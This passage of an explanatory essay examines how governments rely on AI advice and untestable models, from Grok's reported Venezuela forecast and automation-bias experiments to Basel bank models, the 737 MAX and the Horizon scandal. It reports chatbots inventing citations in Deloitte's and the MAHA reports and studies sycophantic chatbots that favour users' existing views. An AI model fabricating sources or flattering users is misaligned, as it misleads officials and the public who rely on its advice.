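One reason is that the question was easy. Millions of Venezuelans had left the country under Maduro, and the opposition's tallies from the 2024 election showed him losing heavily, so most people who followed the news would have given the same answer. If a good forecaster would be right about such a question 95 per cent of the time and a poor one 85 per cent, somebody who starts out thinking Grok is equally likely to be either should be about 53 per cent confident that it is good after one correct answer. On a harder question, with figures of 90 and 60 per cent, their confidence would rise to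 60 per cent. Neither increase is large enough to justify calling the system ingenious.

The forecast that "many" Venezuelans would celebrate was also vague. It would have been correct if one in fifty celebrated and the other forty-nine were frightened or furious. It is also unclear which celebrations impressed Trump. A later congressional letter about the episode referred to exiled Venezuelans in the United States, and the joy of people who had fled Maduro is weak evidence of how those who stayed felt.

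Grok may have made a dozen predictions over several hours, and an impressed user is likely to remember the one that came true.

Even a precise and correct forecast of the crowds would have been little help to Trump, who also needed to know who would govern Venezuela next, how other countries would respond and how many people might die. Power passed to Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, and a prediction of happy crowds did not indicate that it would.

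TIME's account does not show that Grok's answer caused the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when the meeting took place. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) stated that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the later operation. Concluding that it did would require some sign that Trump would have held back if Grok had predicted riots. Advice can also matter by making leaders surer of a decision they were already leaning toward, and less willing to listen to objections. The larger effect may be on later decisions, if a president who thinks a chatbot ingenious gives its next answer more weight than one lucky forecast justifies.

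### The request for the records

Two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin of the Judiciary Committee and Robert Garcia of the Oversight Committee, made the first formal attempt to find out more. In a letter dated 28 October 2026, they asked Trump whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). The letter is not independent confirmation of the story, since it cites TIME's article and TechCrunch's summary of it.

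Raskin and Garcia argued that any questions the president and his staff had put to chatbots in their official work, along with the answers, belong to the United States. They relied on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which covers documents that the president or his immediate staff create or receive in carrying out official duties. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that they also requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November on record keeping, contracts with AI companies, security safeguards and any past incidents that had raised concerns. As members of the minority party, they could not compel the White House to comply. Cortellessa (2026), in TIME's follow-up, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, described the demand as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won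 the House in the following week's elections.

Unlike an anonymous official, a transcript could show how Trump worded the question, whether Grok hedged, and what else Grok got right or wrong that day, though it would not show why Trump acted.

Whether such records survive elsewhere in government depends partly on officials' own judgment. Wilkinson reported that the National Archives has told agencies to keep AI exchanges as records if they rely on them in making decisions, but each agency decides when its staff's use goes beyond personal convenience. An official who does not realise how much a chatbot has influenced them may therefore sincerely conclude that there is nothing to keep.

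The letter also blamed failures of military AI for the near-boarding of the Chinese ship and for an American strike that killed at least 123 children at an Iranian elementary school. The claim about the school is much more doubtful. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said humans were responsible, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Investigators found two central failures, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cited the Los Angeles Times. The military had missed a note in which an intelligence analyst identified the building as a school, and its computer systems did not communicate with each other.

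Military Times relayed an earlier CNN report that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and that a central question was whether a human had verified the target. Verification might not have helped much, because anyone who compared the coordinates with the same outdated file would have found a match. The useful check would have been to compare the file with the analyst's note or a recent photograph.

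### Official reports with invented references

Two episodes from 2025 are better documented than any of the military ones, because anybody with a library card could confirm what was wrong.

The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it included an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited academic works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor whose writing he knew. A corrected version published in October added a disclosure that Deloitte had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

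In the same year, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on childhood disease, with more than 500 references. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, confirmed that she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report attributed to her. The Washington Post found that some of the web links contained a marker that OpenAI's tools insert. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the administration issued a corrected version without confirming that anybody had used AI. The markers and the type of error strongly suggest that a chatbot was involved.

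A clerk could have found these mistakes by looking up each reference, but a small spot check might well have missed them. With seven invented studies among 500 references, checking 20 at random would have given about a one in four chance of finding at least one. Checking 100 would have raised the chance to about four in five. Software can look up all 500 in a few minutes and leave a person to investigate those it cannot find.

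The Australian and American departments both insisted that the corrections did not affect the substance of the reports. This may be true, since a false footnote does not make a recommendation wrong. But if a claim still stands after its source turns out not to exist, that source never supported it, and readers need to know what did. The Australian department had paid Deloitte to supply that support.

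The same problem could now affect reports that legislators rely on. According to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), the Pentagon uses AI to write some of the reports it owes to Congress, and it is unclear how it checks them for accuracy. The article compared this with the consulting firm KPMG's withdrawal of a report on the use of AI in business after the research group GPTZero exposed false claims in its case studies.

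### How widely do governments use AI advice?

The US Government Accountability Office (2025) examined the AI inventories of 11 federal agencies and found that the number of listed uses grew from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, grew from 32 to 282. These totals are a poor measure of how many decisions AI advice influences, because one entry may be a tool that sorts a few hundred emails and another a chatbot available to a whole department.

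The inventories also omit many relevant uses of AI. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses, so the chatbot in the ship case need not appear in any inventory. An inventory would normally include a system that an agency buys for a stated purpose, but not an official's request for a chatbot's opinion. Officials have used chatbots to help choose which humanities grants to cancel and to draft bills, and they can start doing this in an afternoon.

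Surveys come closer to measuring what people do. Bright, Enock, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024) surveyed 938 British public service professionals, including health workers and teachers, for *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*. They found that 22 per cent already used generative AI in their work, and that 61 per cent of respondents who knew of its use in their field trusted its output. In a later British government trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure does not measure changes in the quality of their work.

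These numbers are now old, and use has almost certainly risen since. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy of giving all three million of its military and civilian staff access to leading AI models, according to a memo that The Jerusalem Post quoted from CNN. Agencies use different tools under different safety standards. Wilkinson reported that the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management use Grok to varying degrees, although more than 30 civic groups had urged the government in February to remove it because of its record on accuracy and neutrality.

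### Advice that served a government well

Successful advice seldom makes the news, so a collection of reported cases will exaggerate how often AI advice goes wrong. Some of the reported successes are also hard to assess. Fortune (2024) described Sable Spear, a 2019 American intelligence operation against fentanyl trafficking in which a contractor's AI system found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts. The same contractor later forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. As with Grok, this was a single forecast that came true, and in this case the company selling the system had an interest in publicising it. The longer list of suspects is more promising, but its value depends on how many of the companies were trafficking.

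A Greek system called Eva has a much better record. In summer 2020, Greece reopened to tourists without enough laboratory capacity to test them all for COVID-19. From August to November, Eva used arriving travellers' origin, age and sex to recommend which of them to test at all 40 points of entry. Border staff could not have judged whether a young man from one region was a better choice than an older woman from another. They did not need to, because the laboratories reported within about two days whether the tested travellers were infected, and Eva used the results to update its recommendations.

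*Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and at least 1.25 times as many as policies that relied on each country's published infection statistics. Eva's builders did this evaluation themselves, and they estimated the results of the alternatives instead of running them alongside Eva. But they had thousands of laboratory results from people whose infections could not have been in any training data.

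Eva also reserved some tests for groups of travellers about which it had little recent data, a step many systems of this kind omit. If it had recommended testing only the travellers it rated most likely to be infected, it would have collected no data on the rest, and an outbreak in a country considered safe could have gone unnoticed. The reserved tests found fewer infections on the day, but they gave the government a way to discover that Eva's earlier advice was out of date.

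## How often do officials follow wrong AI advice, and does human review catch it?

Greece could check Eva's advice against laboratory results within two days. Most government systems have no such test, so governments rely on officials to reject bad advice. Experiments provide some support for this arrangement. Participants seldom followed AI advice blindly, and staff in one American county made good decisions in many cases where a faulty system gave them the wrong score. But most of these people could see evidence against the advice, and some accepted advice mainly when it matched what they already thought.

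### Advice to dismiss a teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to believe the scores or the evaluations.

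In the first study, with 605 citizens, 11.5 per cent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9 per cent did so when it came from consultants. In the second study, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent. Neither difference was reliable. About four in five participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. In the third study, 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8 per cent compared with 8.6 per cent).

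These results are evidence against the idea that people give algorithms special deference. They don't show that participants were right to reject the scores, because the task had no correct answer. A participant who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy had a decent reason to follow the score, since they didn't know how often the personnel officer was right.

The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the low score when the teacher was called El Amrani, and 8.6 per cent when the teacher had a typically Dutch name. The difference, roughly 47 people against 35, only just passed a one-sided statistical test and came mostly from participants advised by consultants. Among those advised by the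 algorithm, the rates were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent, but the study was too small to establish that the source of the advice mattered.

The civil servants in the third study did the opposite. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher 5.0 per cent of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent of the time when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attributed this mainly to the timing of the survey. They ran it in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's algorithm had treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the civil servants named the scandal as an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, which fits this explanation. The civil servants may also have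 been trying to make a good impression, because the survey came from a government-owned panel.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a realistic mock predictive-policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust.

If officers follow the system's advice only when they already agree with it, the advice changes no decisions and the force gains nothing from buying the system. Review also can't catch a mistake that the officer and the system share. They could easily share mistakes if the system was trained on records of earlier officers' decisions.

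Studies conflict on whether explanations change how much people rely on AI advice, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The paper also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a task with a definite answer, whereas in the teacher experiment nobody could say which decision was correct. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

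The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries including the United States. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public group followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public group followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent.

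The two groups apparently rejected correct advice in 45.1 and 44.4 per cent of trials, much more often than they accepted wrong advice. These figures may be unreliable. Kahn and colleagues wrote that they had looked for trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are close to the expected number of all trials with AI advice. Four of the nine versions of the task included AI advice, so 702 people with five easier trials each should have had about 1,560 such trials, and the reported total is 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the reported total is 516. The AI should have contradicted the participant's first answer in only about half of those trials.

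The totals therefore seem to include people who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed, and to count them as rejecting correct advice. If so, the experiment greatly exaggerates algorithm aversion. It would also understate automation bias, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. Correcting for this would probably widen the gap between the groups, since the public made more mistakes of their own.

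Armed forces have both followed wrong advice from automated systems and rejected correct advice. In 2003, Patriot missile crews relying partly on a faulty automated identification system shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

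It is hard to say why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues thought the cadets' military education and training with AI had probably helped. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the public were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The cadets still did better after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but no adjustment could remove the effect of testing the groups in different years. The public took part in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took part in 2025.

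The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The public changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of trials respectively. It is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, but doing so did not help the cadets here because the advice was equally likely to be wrong in either case.

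The 702 young people came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little background relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people with the most background. A short training course might therefore make some officials more likely to trust AI too much, if it takes them from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little.

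### A real fault at a child-welfare hotline

Better evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored most cases from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be taken from home or reported again. If the risk of removal was high enough, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

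A technical fault then fed the tool wrong data, often replacing facts about a family with zeros, so staff saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the staff's decisions with the scores they should have seen, using errors that would have been unethical to introduce on purpose.

Hotline staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, and around 30 per cent of the others. The social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, and for 15 per cent of the rest. The hotline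 staff therefore seem to have noticed real problems that the score did not reflect.

Staff investigated 57 per cent of the cases with mistaken labels, compared with about 45 per cent of all cases both before and after the tool arrived. Some of the investigations that followed a mistaken label may have been warranted, because such a label did not mean that a child was safe. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a family just below the threshold may still need a visit. One therefore can't treat the 43 per cent of mistaken labels that staff overrode as the catch rate for human review.

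It helped that the staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

Human review limited the damage because the staff corrected individual decisions, but they apparently did not discover the fault. They saw only the final score, and a surprisingly low score for one family could have had many innocent causes. If the county had judged the tool by the final decisions, the staff's corrections might have helped to hide the problem.

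### Chatbots that agree with the user

Unlike a risk score, which is only a number, a chatbot's advice can include arguments. These tend to favour what the user already thinks, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Officials who take the arguments at face value are likely to end up with a more extreme version of their original view.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this on about 1,500 American adults. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating a tax bill. In another, participants said how strongly they supported a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes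 before deciding.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. But it moved people away from that leaning. Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat, about a fifth of the gap between them. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the gap to grow.

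A second version of the chatbot was instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77 per cent, and participants no longer converged, ending up about as far apart as those with no chatbot. Even this stronger flattery therefore only cancelled the benefit of the advice.

One explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the remaining arguments. In the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and people converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more, perhaps because they knew what to expect. Conlon and Schwardmann then put the same opening messages to 102 other models, including some of the leading models of September 2026. All of them favoured the user's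 side, but none did so as much as the more sycophantic version of the chatbot. The researchers found no upward trend in this favouritism since 2024.

This is encouraging for officials who ask a chatbot about an open question, but it is weaker evidence about a president who has wanted to do something for months. The participants had only just formed their leanings, had no reputation to defend, and had no colleagues trying to please them. The chats also made participants more confident that they had decided well, including in tasks where nobody could tell whether they had.

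*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that was closer to government work. As part of a university course assignment, 69 people played city managers. In each round, they forecast a figure such as the number of applications for a municipal grant, saw a recommended number, and forecast again. The researchers had fixed the recommended numbers in advance and labelled them as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

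When participants saw a single recommendation, they gave it a weight of 0.65 in their final forecasts if it came from the city's system, and 0.55 if it came from the personal assistant or the human expert. A weight of 1 would mean complete deference, and 0 ignoring the advice. The estimates are too uncertain to show that people preferred the city's system, and a different way of averaging put the human expert first. Forecasts improved after advice in every part of the game. In the first part, the average error fell from 69 to 46. The study had no comparison group without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the forecast a second time.

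The most useful finding for government may be that participants obtained fewer second opinions as getting one became harder. In some rounds they could always see the city's recommendation, but had to type a code within ten seconds to see their personal assistant's. They obtained it in 51 per cent of rounds with a four-character code, 30 per cent with a ten-character code, and 20 per cent when they had only eight seconds to type the ten characters. The difficulty rose as the game went on, so boredom may explain part of the decline. Still, if a few extra characters can put people off a second opinion, a ministry should not expect busy officials to request one when that means filling in a form and waiting a week.

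Advisers may also change what they recommend if they expect the official to ask a chatbot as well. Liu and Sinchaisri showed mathematically that an adviser who expects the chatbot's figure to be too high does best to recommend one that is too low. When they tried a simple version of this on the participants, the average final error was 24.9 with the adjusted advice and 30.3 without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The tactic would also mislead any official who took the adviser's figure literally without consulting the chatbot.

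### Why the results differ

Older research on pilots and doctors found much more automation bias than the Dutch studies did. One likely reason is that the school-board members had the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, so they could reject the advice without looking for anything. The analyst in the Chinese ship case had to go back to the manifest to find such evidence, and nothing in the chatbot's answer gave a reason to. Automation bias includes failing to look for contrary evidence, which the teacher experiment could not detect. The aircraft experiment also did not test a related danger, that people fail to act because a system raised no alarm.

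Experience with a system also affects how often people follow its wrong advice. The Dutch participants encountered the scoring algorithm only once, whereas pilots spend years with equipment that nearly always works. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warned that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that perform well. The earlier arithmetic on human review assumed that reviewers catch a constant share of errors. If they check less carefully as systems improve, review will start to do harm at a lower level of system accuracy.

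Time pressure and complicated tasks increase reliance on automated advice, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. People rely on it less blindly when they have to answer for their decisions, but an official who expects blame only for overriding the computer has a personal reason to obey it. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's permission to reject a mandatory label but not to follow one. They still rejected a third of these labels, but the rule was a poor way to encourage independent judgment.

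The largest difference may be how much the reviewer knows compared with the adviser. The hotline staff had information that the tool lacked, and the cadets could see the aircraft's wings for themselves. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could confirm the answer by looking. Kahn and colleagues therefore left those rounds out of their measures of automation bias and algorithm aversion. This was sound for measuring errors, but the omitted rounds are the closest to advice that officials cannot evaluate.

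Most of the tasks with a measured error rate had a known right answer. An aircraft was either friendly or hostile, and the city manager's grant programme received a definite number of applications. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research on overreliance focused on such tasks, and that overreliance is harder to detect when there is no clear standard of correctness.

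Policy advice usually lacks such a standard. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure how far a chatbot moved people's support for the policy that would raise both incomes and inflation, but not whether it moved their support in the right direction.

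## What happened when regulators relied on experts or models they could not test?

Experiments on officials last minutes or hours, and the experimenters usually know the right answer. Outside experiments, governments have relied for years on experts and models they had no good way to test. Four of the best-documented failures come from banking, aviation, the British Post Office and a Dutch benefits agency. None involved a chatbot, and in most of them an outsider could have seen signs of trouble without understanding the model or software.

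### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses without failing. The international rules agreed in Basel set the minimum at 8 per cent of the bank's loans, after weighting each loan for risk. Regulators originally set the weights themselves, but so crudely that a loan to a solid manufacturer often counted the same as one to a struggling restaurant. Under the second version of the rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could calculate the weights with their own models once the supervisor had approved the models.

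The most important number in such a model is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. For example, a bank might make a company a €1 million loan that runs for two and a half years and would lose 45 per cent of its value in a default. If the bank puts the probability of default at 1 per cent, the Basel formula requires about €74,000 of capital. If the bank puts it at 0.5 per cent, the requirement falls by about a quarter, to about €56,000.

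A supervisor would struggle to notice such a difference. Suppose a model predicts that five of a bank's 500 company loans, or 1 per cent, will default in a year, when the true rate is 1.5 per cent. The supervisor decides to challenge the bank only if at least ten loans default, because that would happen by chance in about 3 per cent of years if the model were accurate. At the true rate, it would happen in only about 22 per cent of years. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so the bank could blame a bad year on the economy.

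Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, had much better evidence because they could study individual loans from many German banks. The banks had moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules within the same bank. In the working-paper version, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often than loans made under the old rules, even though they had lower risk weights.

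Behn and colleagues found more underreporting of risk at the banks that gained more from it. The underreporting could have been an honest mistake, since a model built on data from good years will underestimate risk in a crisis, but honest mistakes should not depend on how much a bank gains from them. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. A supervisor could have compared interest rates with reported risks without examining the models.

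The harm this did is harder to measure. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) concluded that large banks often used their freedom to reduce capital, and that this amplified the risk to the whole financial system, as in the 2008 crisis. But German banks had only just started using the models when that crisis began, so the German data cannot show how much the models contributed to it.

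The main fix is the *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's models can lower its capital requirement, whether or not the supervisor finds anything wrong with them. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the regulators' standard weights. It must then use the models' total or 72.5 per cent of the standard total, whichever is higher. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and its minimum capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

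In 2026 the floor is in force in some places and contested in others. The European Union has applied its version since January 2025, with a longer transition than the Basel rules provided for, according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*. The EU's floor is 55 per cent in 2026, so it would not yet affect the bank in the example. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and plans to apply most of them from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). Eurofi's earlier summary, *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025), gave 2030 as the year the British floor will be fully phased in.

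American regulators instead proposed rules without a general floor in March 2026. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, noted that the proposal also removes most of the banks' own models for credit and operational risk, which leaves less for a floor to limit. Banks would keep using models mainly for trading, and Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported that the United States would leave out the floor there as well. The lack of a floor is less worrying for trading models because they predict possible losses every day, so a supervisor can compare those predictions with about 250 results a year. A model of company defaults takes years to build up a useful record.

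The American plans have prompted calls in Europe for similar relief. CEPS argued against weakening the European floor, partly because it found no evidence that capital requirements had constrained lending by euro area banks.

But the floor restores an incentive that regulators had introduced the models to remove. Once a bank is at the floor, a safe loan and a risky one with the same standard weight require the same capital, so the bank has a reason to choose the risky one and collect the higher interest. A bank above the floor can still understate its risks, since the floor lets models reduce the standard figure by up to 27.5 per cent.

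### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs but has far fewer engineers than the companies it regulates. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturers' employees, whom the manufacturers continue to pay, to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

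The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In the version Boeing first described to the FAA, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The final version relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it.

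The inspector general's 2020 timeline of the certification found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents that explained the change. A review panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

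In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had known about this test and had not told the agency. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reported the committee's view that these employees had a conflict of interest. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, but the inspector general and the international panel independently support its main point about what the FAA did not know.

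An FAA engineer would have easily understood why it is dangerous for one faulty sensor to cause an aircraft's nose to pitch down repeatedly. But the agency could not check the design because Boeing had the relevant facts, and the employees who were supposed to pass them on depended on Boeing for their careers.

The first crash was in Indonesia in October 2018. The clearest warning came that December, when the FAA estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash was in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars.

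Congress kept the system of delegation but changed its terms in a December 2020 law. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. These rules address the failures over MCAS quite directly, but they cannot by themselves make employees willing to speak up. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

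The FAA also took back a smaller power in November 2019, when it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each finished 737 MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025 it partly restored this power, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Alternating gives the FAA an unusually good way to check Boeing's inspections. If the FAA's own inspectors regularly find more defects than Boeing's do, the agency will have a reason to doubt Boeing's inspections.

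### Courts that presumed the computer was right

In Britain, the criminal courts deferred to a computer system called Horizon. It was supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu and produced the accounts for local post offices from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of these post offices, had to replace any money missing from their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of theft or false accounting, and it could bring the prosecution itself.

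The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The average rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Such a large rise after a change of software is a good reason to test the software. The Post Office could have believed that a better system was catching thieves whom the old accounts had missed, and the numbers alone do not rule this out. No jury was shown the overall rise, because each trial concerned one branch.

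The law made it easy to avoid checking whether Horizon worked. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, explains that courts in England and Wales treat a computer as having worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In theory, the prosecution still had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and the accused only had to produce some evidence of a fault, but that evidence was in Fujitsu's records. Computer Weekly published a complaint that the party without access to Horizon had to explain how it was unreliable, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no similar duty to disclose possible faults.

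Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, tried to challenge the Horizon system. Her lawyers hired a computer expert and repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data, but the trial went ahead without much of it. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2010 the jury convicted Misra of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021.

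By then, a civil case had shown that outsiders could test Horizon if they had enough money and the right documents. A group of 555 claimants obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending the system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). No single subpostmaster could have afforded to check Horizon's accounts this way.

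The harm to people was much greater. People went to prison, lost their homes and paid the Post Office money they had never owed. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024, and the government has paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

Campaigners often trace the convictions to the repeal of section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, after the Law Commission concluded that it served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argued that the commission's conclusions were wrong and that the presumption had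 always been questionable.

Section 69 might not have saved many subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. A Fujitsu engineer could probably have given a similar assurance about Horizon. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had breached it. A rule requiring prosecutors to hand over the error log would have addressed the problem more directly than one requiring a witness to vouch for the system.

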